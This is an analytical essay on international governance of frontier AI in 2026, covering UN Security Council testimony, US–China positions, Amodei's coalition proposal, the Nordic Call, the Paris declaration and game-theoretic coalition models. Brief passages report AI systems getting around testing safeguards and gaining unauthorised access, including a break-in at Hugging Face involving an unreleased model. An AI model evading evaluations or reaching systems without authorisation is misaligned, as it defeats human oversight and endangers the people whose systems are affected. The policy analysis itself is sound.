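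Better training methods are a more serious problem for the draft, because they let developers build the same model with less compute. The draft limits research partly for this reason, but those limits would be among the hardest parts to enforce and the most objectionable to anyone who values open science. The treaty would also mean giving up whatever benefits more capable models might bring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Even their plan centres on a coalition led by the United States and China rather than starting from universal membership.

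### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), which reports Bengio's call for licensing.

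| Speaker | Standards and reporting | Checking | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Common definition of an AI incident; shared reporting system | – | Licences for frontier AI; agreements promoting AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common measures of capability and risk; rapid incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats | – | – |
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control; notice of serious incidents | Systems for states to assess models and verify commitments | Narrow bans all states can support, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons |

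All three wanted countries to share information about incidents. So did Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. Sharing incident information between countries is probably the easiest request to meet, because governments can do so without first agreeing on which models are too dangerous.

The two company leaders asked for less than Bengio did. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But his proposals would leave the decision to release a model with the company or its national government. Common standards would also save large developers the cost of meeting different tests in each country. Those savings don't make the standards a bad idea, and Amodei's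 proposal for verification would expose companies to more outside scrutiny.

### The United States and China

The American government has consistently opposed a worldwide authority over AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme" and that he wouldn't stifle the industry's growth (Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day, Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

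The administration calls its alternative "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg used the phrase in June 2026 to describe partnerships among free-market economies, and argued that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement along those lines. The United States also has an obvious strategic reason for its position, since a worldwide limit on computing power would hurt it more than any other country.

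The United States is still willing to make narrow deals with China. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

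It is unclear how much that agreement covers. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says it covers "any military decisions" but later refers to a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

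China is publicly more open to global rules. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But neither China nor the United States supported the Nordic-led call for binding safety measures in September 2026. China's commitment is hard to judge because, as long as the United States blocks a UN authority, China can support one without having to admit any inspectors.

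China has also built its own institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. But it sits outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. One of its aims is to widen access to AI technology, and Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years.

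The international law professor Magliveras (2026) sees WAICO as part of a contest between the United States and China to set the world's norms for AI. But other governments don't have to choose a side. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

### What developing countries want

For many poorer countries, the more immediate danger is being left without the technology. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

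Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, explained at the Security Council how the two aims can conflict. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", with a few countries or companies controlling access. The nuclear treaty, which Pakistan never joined, gives this warning some force, because it let five states keep their weapons while forbidding its other members to acquire them. A compute limit set just above what was used to train today's best models could likewise preserve the leaders' advantage.

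Developing countries disagree on this. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from that week. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and South Africa wanted a role for Africa. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance.

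These positions leave room for a bargain like the nuclear one. States would accept safety rules in exchange for computing power, training and a vote. But the United States and China, the main countries that could supply the computing power, would also have to accept limits on themselves.

### Does a global risk need every state?

Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries can't contain the risks of frontier AI. This is a strong argument for cooperation but a weaker one for including every country. Two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development today. More countries would need to join as chips spread and training became cheaper.

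Requiring every state's agreement makes a strict text harder to adopt. If each of 193 states independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting it, the chance that all would accept is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 percent. For ten states, it would be about 90 percent. Real governments influence each other, and negotiators rarely let a text fail over one objection. They usually weaken it until the objector can accept it, so worldwide agreements on technology often end up as general principles. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and had not produced a treaty ten years later.

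The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and almost every state has joined, but it has no means of checking whether members comply. The Soviet Union, one of the first members, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining.

In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare relevant laboratories, receive visits and face investigation if another member accused them of cheating. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined violator, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that they could expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

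The same objections apply to AI, because chips that train a harmless model can also train a dangerous one and developers guard their methods closely. American policy on biological weapons may have softened since. In September 2025 Trump promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI the same week. Together, the two statements suggest that the administration objects more to a standing authority over the whole technology than to checking a specific ban.

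The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a nearly universal treaty can have real inspections. It has 193 parties, and by 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. It hasn't prevented every violation, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The negotiators also had help from chemical companies, which worked with them on inspections the industry could accept, and from the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed between themselves to destroy most of their stocks in 1990, two years before negotiators finished the worldwide text.

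That history is a reason to start an AI agreement with the states that host frontier developers and widen it later. The incident channel between the United States and China could be a beginning, although it is far from an agreement to limit or inspect anything. The drawback, which Barbados and Pakistan raised, is that states that join later may find that the first members have written the rules to suit themselves.

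## Proposals for common rules among democracies and large blocs

The EU is so far the only group of states with binding rules for frontier developers, and it already had a common parliament and court when it wrote them. Other groups would start with far fewer shared institutions. Company leaders, researchers and governments have proposed several ways for such groups to set common rules, and the proposals differ most in how they would treat outsiders. Some would deny outsiders advanced chips, while others would let any state join by endorsing a short statement.

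### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a global coalition of democracies. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and argues that a country even three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it matters a great deal which governments are ahead.

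Members would adopt safety laws like the one Anthropic proposes for the United States, which would require outside tests for the four risks and let the government block a release. They would make their standards compatible so that developers could comply with all of them more easily. Their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

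In return, members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely. They would help defend each other against hostile uses of AI and could align their rules for approving medicines so that new treatments reached patients sooner. Amodei also wants them to coordinate economic support if AI causes widespread job losses. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no central regulator.

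Members of the coalition would not supply adversaries with chips or equipment. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive compared with staying outside. The coalition would begin with democracies that already share its aims and later admit other countries that accept its standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join.

The essay leaves open who would decide whether an applicant meets the standards, and what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. The United States would be a difficult first case because its law allows agencies to buy people's data in bulk from private companies and analyse it for surveillance, which Amodei wants to stop. If members must have safeguards against this, the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, would have to change its law to qualify.

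The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. The Cold War comparison fits the chip policy well, since Western governments also coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, but it fits less well with his offer to admit countries that change their conduct. Other critics accept much of the essay but not the coalition. Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) calls the case for letting governments stop dangerous releases important.

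Anthropic has a commercial interest in denying chips to China, because that would hold back its Chinese competitors. But the safety rules would bind Anthropic too, and a government could support them without supporting the chip policy.

### The G7 summit in Évian

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body led by the United States. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum. An American-led body could reach most frontier developers quickly because they are based in the United States, and people elsewhere would benefit from safer models even if their governments never joined. But those governments would depend on tests they had little part in writing. A forum would give them a say, although it couldn't by itself make any member act. Both proposals come from leaders of companies that the rules would cover,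 which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

The G7's main instrument for AI is still its voluntary Hiroshima code of 2023. In November 2026 four of the seven G7 governments (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It credits the Évian meeting with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation and recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Five months after Évian, these governments had not yet decided whether they needed a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents, let alone a standards body.

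### Pax Silica and joint model development

The American government has put more effort into Pax Silica, the partnership on technology supply chains that it launched in December 2025. Its partners include Japan and South Korea, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy for data centres. The partners cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and computing infrastructure, and try to protect sensitive technology from rival powers. They can gain investment and more reliable supplies.

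Pax Silica has much of the industrial power that Amodei's coalition would need, but joining it doesn't commit a government to test models or report accidents. Washington could add safety requirements later, for instance by giving priority in chip orders to countries that require outside testing. That looks unlikely under an administration that promotes these partnerships as an alternative to global governance.

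Countries that don't want to depend on Washington could build their own models. Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a blueprint for mid-sized economies to develop advanced models together. If a frontier programme cost $20 billion a year, few such countries would pay for it alone, but ten could split it for $2 billion each. As joint owners, they could write the rules for testing and releasing the model, and a foreign government couldn't simply switch it off. They would still need chips, and American companies design most of the best ones.

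Joint projects can also take a long time to catch up. European governments backed Airbus from around 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. An AI project that took even three years to match today's best models would still be far behind the newest ones. If it did catch up, it would add another competitor to the race that safety rules are supposed to slow.

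*L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office on 2 December, announced a related public-private initiative to advance European research on "sovereign" AI. The term usually means AI that a country or bloc can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took a more open approach. On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI, they launched an appeal that leaders of any country could endorse. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description.

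The leaders asked for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
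- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The demand for mandatory testing is the strongest of these, but the leaders addressed it to companies, which can't make testing compulsory for their competitors. The leaders didn't specify which public authority should require testing, which models the rule should cover or what the penalty should be. Testing before deployment would also have missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in.

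The proposed institution could eventually matter more, because governments would meet when a model crosses a threshold and could respond before the model spreads. They would first have to agree on the threshold and who measures it, and the leaders committed only to exploring the idea.

Counts of the signatories vary because the list has kept growing. The official launch figure, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of them are Finnish, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were:

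- eight EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- four other European or partly European states: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
- eight from elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to the Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

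The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call when it was launched. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because the signatories could pass every law the Call implies and still have no power to enter the laboratories of OpenAI or its main Chinese competitors. They could set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU already does. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately planned to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

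### The Paris declaration

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a statement seven weeks later, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 leaders, company executives and researchers produced it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, which many of them joined by video. Unlike the Nordic appeal, it has companies among its signatories.

The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also names four civil society signatories,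 including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. According to the Canadian page, the list was still being updated, which probably explains most of the difference.

The versions also differ in wording. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. This addition is small but useful, because governments would otherwise have to take each other's reports on trust.

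The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than the Nordic leaders' demand for testing before deployment. These mechanisms would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the developer noticed the problem in time, and OpenAI did not. They also can't shut down copies of a model that its developer no longer controls.

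The developers promised less on outside testing. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives evaluators little access could argue that it already complies. The signatories also promise to follow strict safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country with no such standards.

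Governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Countries without their own testing laboratories could use these results even if they never signed.

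The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. CeSIA is right about enforcement, because the declaration sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have made specific promises in public, and journalists and legislators can ask them for evidence that they are keeping those promises.

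Some of the same governments are also working in pairs. Three days after the Paris meeting, the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to exchange knowledge about testing advanced models and to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and military AI. Their agreement creates no legal rights or obligations, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it gives both countries a practical reason to keep working together, which a general declaration often lacks.

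The table compares Amodei's plan with three groupings that governments have actually joined.

| Plan | Members | Safety rules | Benefits of joining | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Outside tests for four risks; power to block releases | Chips, defence, faster spread of AI's benefits | No chips or chip-making equipment for adversaries |
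| Pax Silica | United States and supply-chain partners | None for models | Investment and more reliable supplies | Protects technology from rival powers |
| Nordic-led Call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Asks for mandatory testing and incident reports; not binding | A voice in later talks; better access to expertise | Open to leaders of any country |
| Paris declaration | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, some outside evaluation; not binding | Shared evaluation methods and alerts | Open to new endorsements; some results public |

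### Why start with willing states

The usual argument for starting with a small coalition is speed. A small coalition is likely to move faster than the UN, though perhaps not as fast as AI development. The Nordic appeal grew from 20 countries to about 30 in six weeks, and no reluctant government could delay the others, but signatories only had to endorse a page of text. Binding rules take much longer, even among close partners. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later.

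States with similar values may also find it easier to trust each other. An agency that discovers a serious weakness in a model will be more open with foreign agencies that it doesn't expect to exploit the weakness. Independent courts and newspapers can help as well, because they make it harder for a government to hide a broken promise. These advantages hold only on average, since the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons took place inside a democracy.

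Control of chips gives some democracies unusual power. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. The most advanced factories use machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Japan supplies other equipment and materials, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. If these governments acted together, they could offer members a secure supply and make outsiders wait. But the Netherlands was the only one of the five on the Nordic launch list, and only it and Japan signed in Paris.

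The last part of the argument is that a coalition can grow by attracting new members, and the Missile Technology Control Regime offers some support for it. The G7 countries started this agreement in 1987 to limit exports of missile technology. It now has 35 members, including India, which joined in 2016 and gained recognition as a responsible supplier and easier access to technology. But North Korea and Iran built long-range missiles outside the regime, so the appeal of membership did not stop the most determined outsiders.

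A coalition's appeal also depends on what its members can offer. Amodei's coalition would offer chips and protection, which many governments badly want. The Nordic and Paris statements offer mainly influence and information. Governments give up little by joining them, which helps explain their quick growth, but a government that stays out doesn't lose much either.

### Who counts as a democracy

A coalition of democracies needs a way to decide who belongs. In 2021 President Joe Biden invited more than 100 governments to a Summit for Democracy. The list included Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but left out Singapore and Hungary, an EU member. Any such list reflects the host's diplomatic interests as well as its view of other countries' elections.

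The AI groupings have avoided this problem by not requiring members to be democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classifies Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as not free, and all four were on the Nordic launch list. Pax Silica also includes monarchies.

Amodei proposes judging later applicants by whether they meet the coalition's standards. This works fairly well for safety, because an inspector can check whether a country requires outside tests without deciding whether its last election was fair. The ban on AI-powered repression is harder to apply. A coalition that admitted a monarchy with valuable data centres and ignored its surveillance would lose much of its claim to stand for shared values. If it refused to admit the monarchy, it might lose the data centres to a rival.

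The same choice affects the coalition's legitimacy. Governments that see its rules as the gatekeeping Pakistan warned of can promote rival rules. Russia, for example, refused to join the cybercrime convention that the Council of Europe opened in 2001 and instead promoted a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. China's AI organisation could likewise become a venue for competing standards.

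The Nordic leaders tried to reduce this risk by including Kenya and South Africa and by asking for expertise to reach every region. Their launch list still had no country from Latin America or South Asia. A coalition could go further by giving late joiners a vote on revising the rules, but the founders would then risk later members weakening them.

### Risks from outside the coalition

Membership also determines how much danger a coalition can reduce, since a model from an outside country can harm people inside it. Suppose ten developers worldwide each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, which gives an expected 0.2 accidents a year. Common rules halve the risk from each developer they cover. If members host eight of the ten, the expected number is:

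(8 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.02) = 0.12

That is a reduction of 40 percent. If the members host only one developer, the number falls to 0.19, a reduction of 5 percent, however many governments have signed. The usual reply to the objection about borders is therefore correct that partial protection is better than none, but the amount of protection can vary greatly. This reply also depends on developers not moving to escape the rules and outsiders not taking more risks in response. Both behaviors affect whether a partial coalition can last.

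Excluding states from a coalition can also make them harder to observe, because scientists and officials who regularly meet their foreign counterparts are more likely to hear early about an accident or a new technique. But members can keep talking to outsiders without sharing chips with them. Washington and Beijing are planning an incident channel despite their rivalry, and Bessent joined the Paris discussions without signing anything. A coalition could invite outsiders to technical meetings and send them urgent warnings while keeping its most sensitive results to itself.

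Chip restrictions also risk pushing rivals to build their own supply chains and take fewer precautions to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive argues that export controls have contributed a great deal to the United States' lead over China. China had made domestic chip production a national goal by 2015, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in 2022, so it would probably have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. The controls may still have made that effort more urgent. They can both support the American lead and spur Chinese chip production, and the balance between these effects may change as Chinese chips improve.

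The effect of a lead on safety depends largely on how members use it. If they are 12 months ahead, a two-month testing period uses up a sixth of their lead. If they are only three months ahead, the same tests use up two thirds, and governments will come under pressure to shorten them. Denying chips to a rival can therefore make caution easier, but it does little for safety if members spend the extra time building more powerful models as fast as they can. Amodei wants democracies both to regulate AI and to outcompete repressive governments, but in a close race they would have to choose between the two.

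### When the strongest member acts alone

The United States would bring most of the computing power and most of the frontier developers to any coalition it joined. It could also leave or cut off its partners, which would harm them much more than it would harm the United States. The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models one day after Amodei published the essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

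Amodei's promise that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs doesn't solve this problem, because the authority that would protect a small member from American orders at home would also let Washington stop exporting a model. A specific promise of access would be a better safeguard. Members could agree, for example, to give each other 30 days' notice before cutting off a model, except in an emergency, and to let allied security agencies keep using it while they investigate the danger together. Such a promise would have given the allied governments that lost access to Mythos in June time to finish their work or find a substitute.

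The United States would have to accept a limit on its discretion, and the current administration has shown little interest in doing so. Other countries could start without it, as the Nordic and French governments have. But they would have no direct authority over how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google develop models in the United States, and would have to rely mainly on those companies wanting to sell to their citizens.

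## When a partial coalition works and when outsiders defeat it

A coalition lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. Safety rules make this difficult because a state that stays out still benefits when other states make their AI developers more careful, without burdening its own. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it mostly in environmental treaties, where likewise nobody can force a sovereign state to join and a member can usually leave.

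### Self-enforcing treaties

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such an agreement. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member, acting in its own interest, prefers to stay in and comply.

Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state can lawfully escape its treaty duties by giving notice and withdrawing, so a penalty for cheating achieves little if leaving carries no penalty. But a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter smaller breaches, because these tempt a state less and a lighter penalty is enough to prevent them.

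The penalty also has to be credible. Punishing a state usually harms the punishers too, so they may prefer to renegotiate once the state has left. A state that expects this has little to fear from leaving. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, because only a heavy penalty would stop free-riding and heavy penalties are the least credible. Governments can still get everyone to sign by asking for very little, but then every member free-rides by doing too little.

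### An example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states are deciding whether to adopt the same safety rule. Each state that complies loses 4 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that complies alone gets 1 − 4 = −3. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. But a state that then drops out gets 9, because it still benefits from the other nine and no longer loses 4. Whatever the others do, complying leaves a state 3 worse off, so none complies and they all get 0.

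Now suppose each member can deny outsiders something worth 0.7, such as a supply of chips. A member of a coalition of *k* states would face *k* − 1 members if it left, so it stays if:

0.7 × (*k* − 1) > 3

| Members | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving, no penalty | Payoff for leaving, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 2.7 |

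In a coalition of five, each member gains 0.2 by leaving, and every departure weakens the penalty for the next state that leaves. With six members, a state that leaves loses 0.5, so the coalition holds. It also grows, because an outsider facing six members gets 6 − 4.2 = 1.8 but would get 3 by joining.

A coalition of five could grow or shrink depending on who moves first, because an outsider would gain by becoming the sixth member. Founders can reduce the risk of it shrinking by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified it, which protects early signatories from bearing the burden alone.

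The penalty turns a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that this is the best that linking trade to a public good can achieve. It is still a stable outcome for no state to join, so someone has to bring the first six together.

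The threshold also depends on how much members lose by excluding outsiders. If each member loses 0.2 in sales for every state it shuts out, the coalition needs seven members instead of six. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) similarly finds that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to at least 200.

### Nordhaus's climate club

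In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested a penalty of this kind with data on real economies. Club members would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would put less pressure on states to join. For example, it would barely affect American coal-fired power stations, because the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

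Nordhaus ran the 15-region model with four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, and looked for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 percent or more brought in every region. At $50, tariffs of 5 percent or more achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

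A tariff on outsiders can change whether a country gains by joining the club. With a carbon price of $25, no tariff, and the other rich countries already in the club, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off.

Coalitions with high carbon price targets fail because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, while the penalty for staying out does not. At medium tariffs, the $100 target even produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because so few regions joined.

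### What carries over to AI

Stricter AI rules probably need heavier penalties too. Reporting incidents is a small burden, so a government might stay in the coalition just to receive other states' reports. A state with frontier developers could lose a great deal under a cap on training compute, and shared reports would not make up for that loss.

The tariff is harder to copy. In Nordhaus's model, members gain from taxing outsiders' goods, so they have good reason to carry out the threat, whereas a state that refuses to sell chips loses the sales. Nordhaus also assumes that reformed trade law would forbid retaliation. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A coalition that cut China off from chips should expect similar restrictions.

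Another difference is that every region in the climate model produces emissions, whereas very few states host frontier developers. A state with no such developers can still strengthen the penalty on outsiders by closing its market to them, but its own safety law adds little protection against a frontier accident.

Nordhaus also models each extra ton of carbon as equally harmful. He warns that a catastrophic threshold, beyond which damage is unlimited, could make coalitions unstable, but he does not model one. Some AI risks may well have such a threshold.

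### When one careless state is enough

The ten-state example assumes that each complying state makes everyone safer by the same amount. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case where this assumption fails. On a low-lying island, each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so raising the others doesn't help. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest-link" problem.

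For AI, the weakest link is the least careful state among those that can build the dangerous system, however lax the laws are elsewhere.

| Risk | How precautions combine | What partial rules achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm | Each state mainly protects its own residents | A lot, even for one state |
| Cyberattack | Attackers can pick the least restricted model, but each repaired system reduces the damage | A moderate amount |
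| Loss of control | Each careful developer removes some risk, but a careless one can still cause a disaster | Depends on which developers the members host |
| Misuse, such as building biological weapons | Close to weakest-link once a capable model is easy to obtain | Mostly delay |

Misuse fits Hirshleifer's description best. If ten models could help someone make a dangerous virus and eight refuse, that person will use one of the other two. Rules for the eight still help if the other two are less capable. The rules also give more time to put defences such as DNA screening in place.

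An attacker looking for software flaws can shop around in the same way. But a hospital that repairs its systems is safer whatever other hospitals do, and when one country finds a flaw and publishes a fix, everyone can install it. Hirshleifer calls a problem that the best effort alone can solve "best-shot". A coalition with the strongest models could therefore protect outsiders too.

A partial coalition can reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but developers outside it can keep that risk high. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a tenth has a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. Rules that cut the risk from each of the nine to 0.1 percent would lower the total to about 11 percent. That is a large improvement, but even perfect safety at all nine would leave a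 10 percent risk. At that point, persuading the tenth developer to take modest precautions would reduce the total more than anything further the other nine could do.

One advantage of weakest-link problems is that free-riding doesn't benefit the free-rider. A citizen who builds a low wall gets flooded too, so each citizen has good reason to match the others. Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, which is encouraging if every capable state believes in the danger. The hard cases are governments that don't believe in it or can't afford the precautions, where evidence and money may do more than penalties.

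### Leakage

Rules that only some countries adopt can also move risk instead of reducing it. A developer might open its next laboratory in a country without rules, or customers might switch to a foreign model with fewer restrictions. How much risk moves depends on what the rules require companies to do.

Delay seems to affect where companies build data centres more than cost does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over its lifetime. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the paper's ranking of places to build, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A rule that held up construction could therefore drive data centres abroad, but a testing bill of $10 million a year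 would matter far less. Legislators can also attach duties to the developer or its sales, so that the duties still apply if the computers move.

Chips also reach China through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, a unit that converts different chips into the computing power of Nvidia's H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The smuggling estimates exclude computing power that Chinese customers rented in foreign data centres, a practice Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal under American rules.

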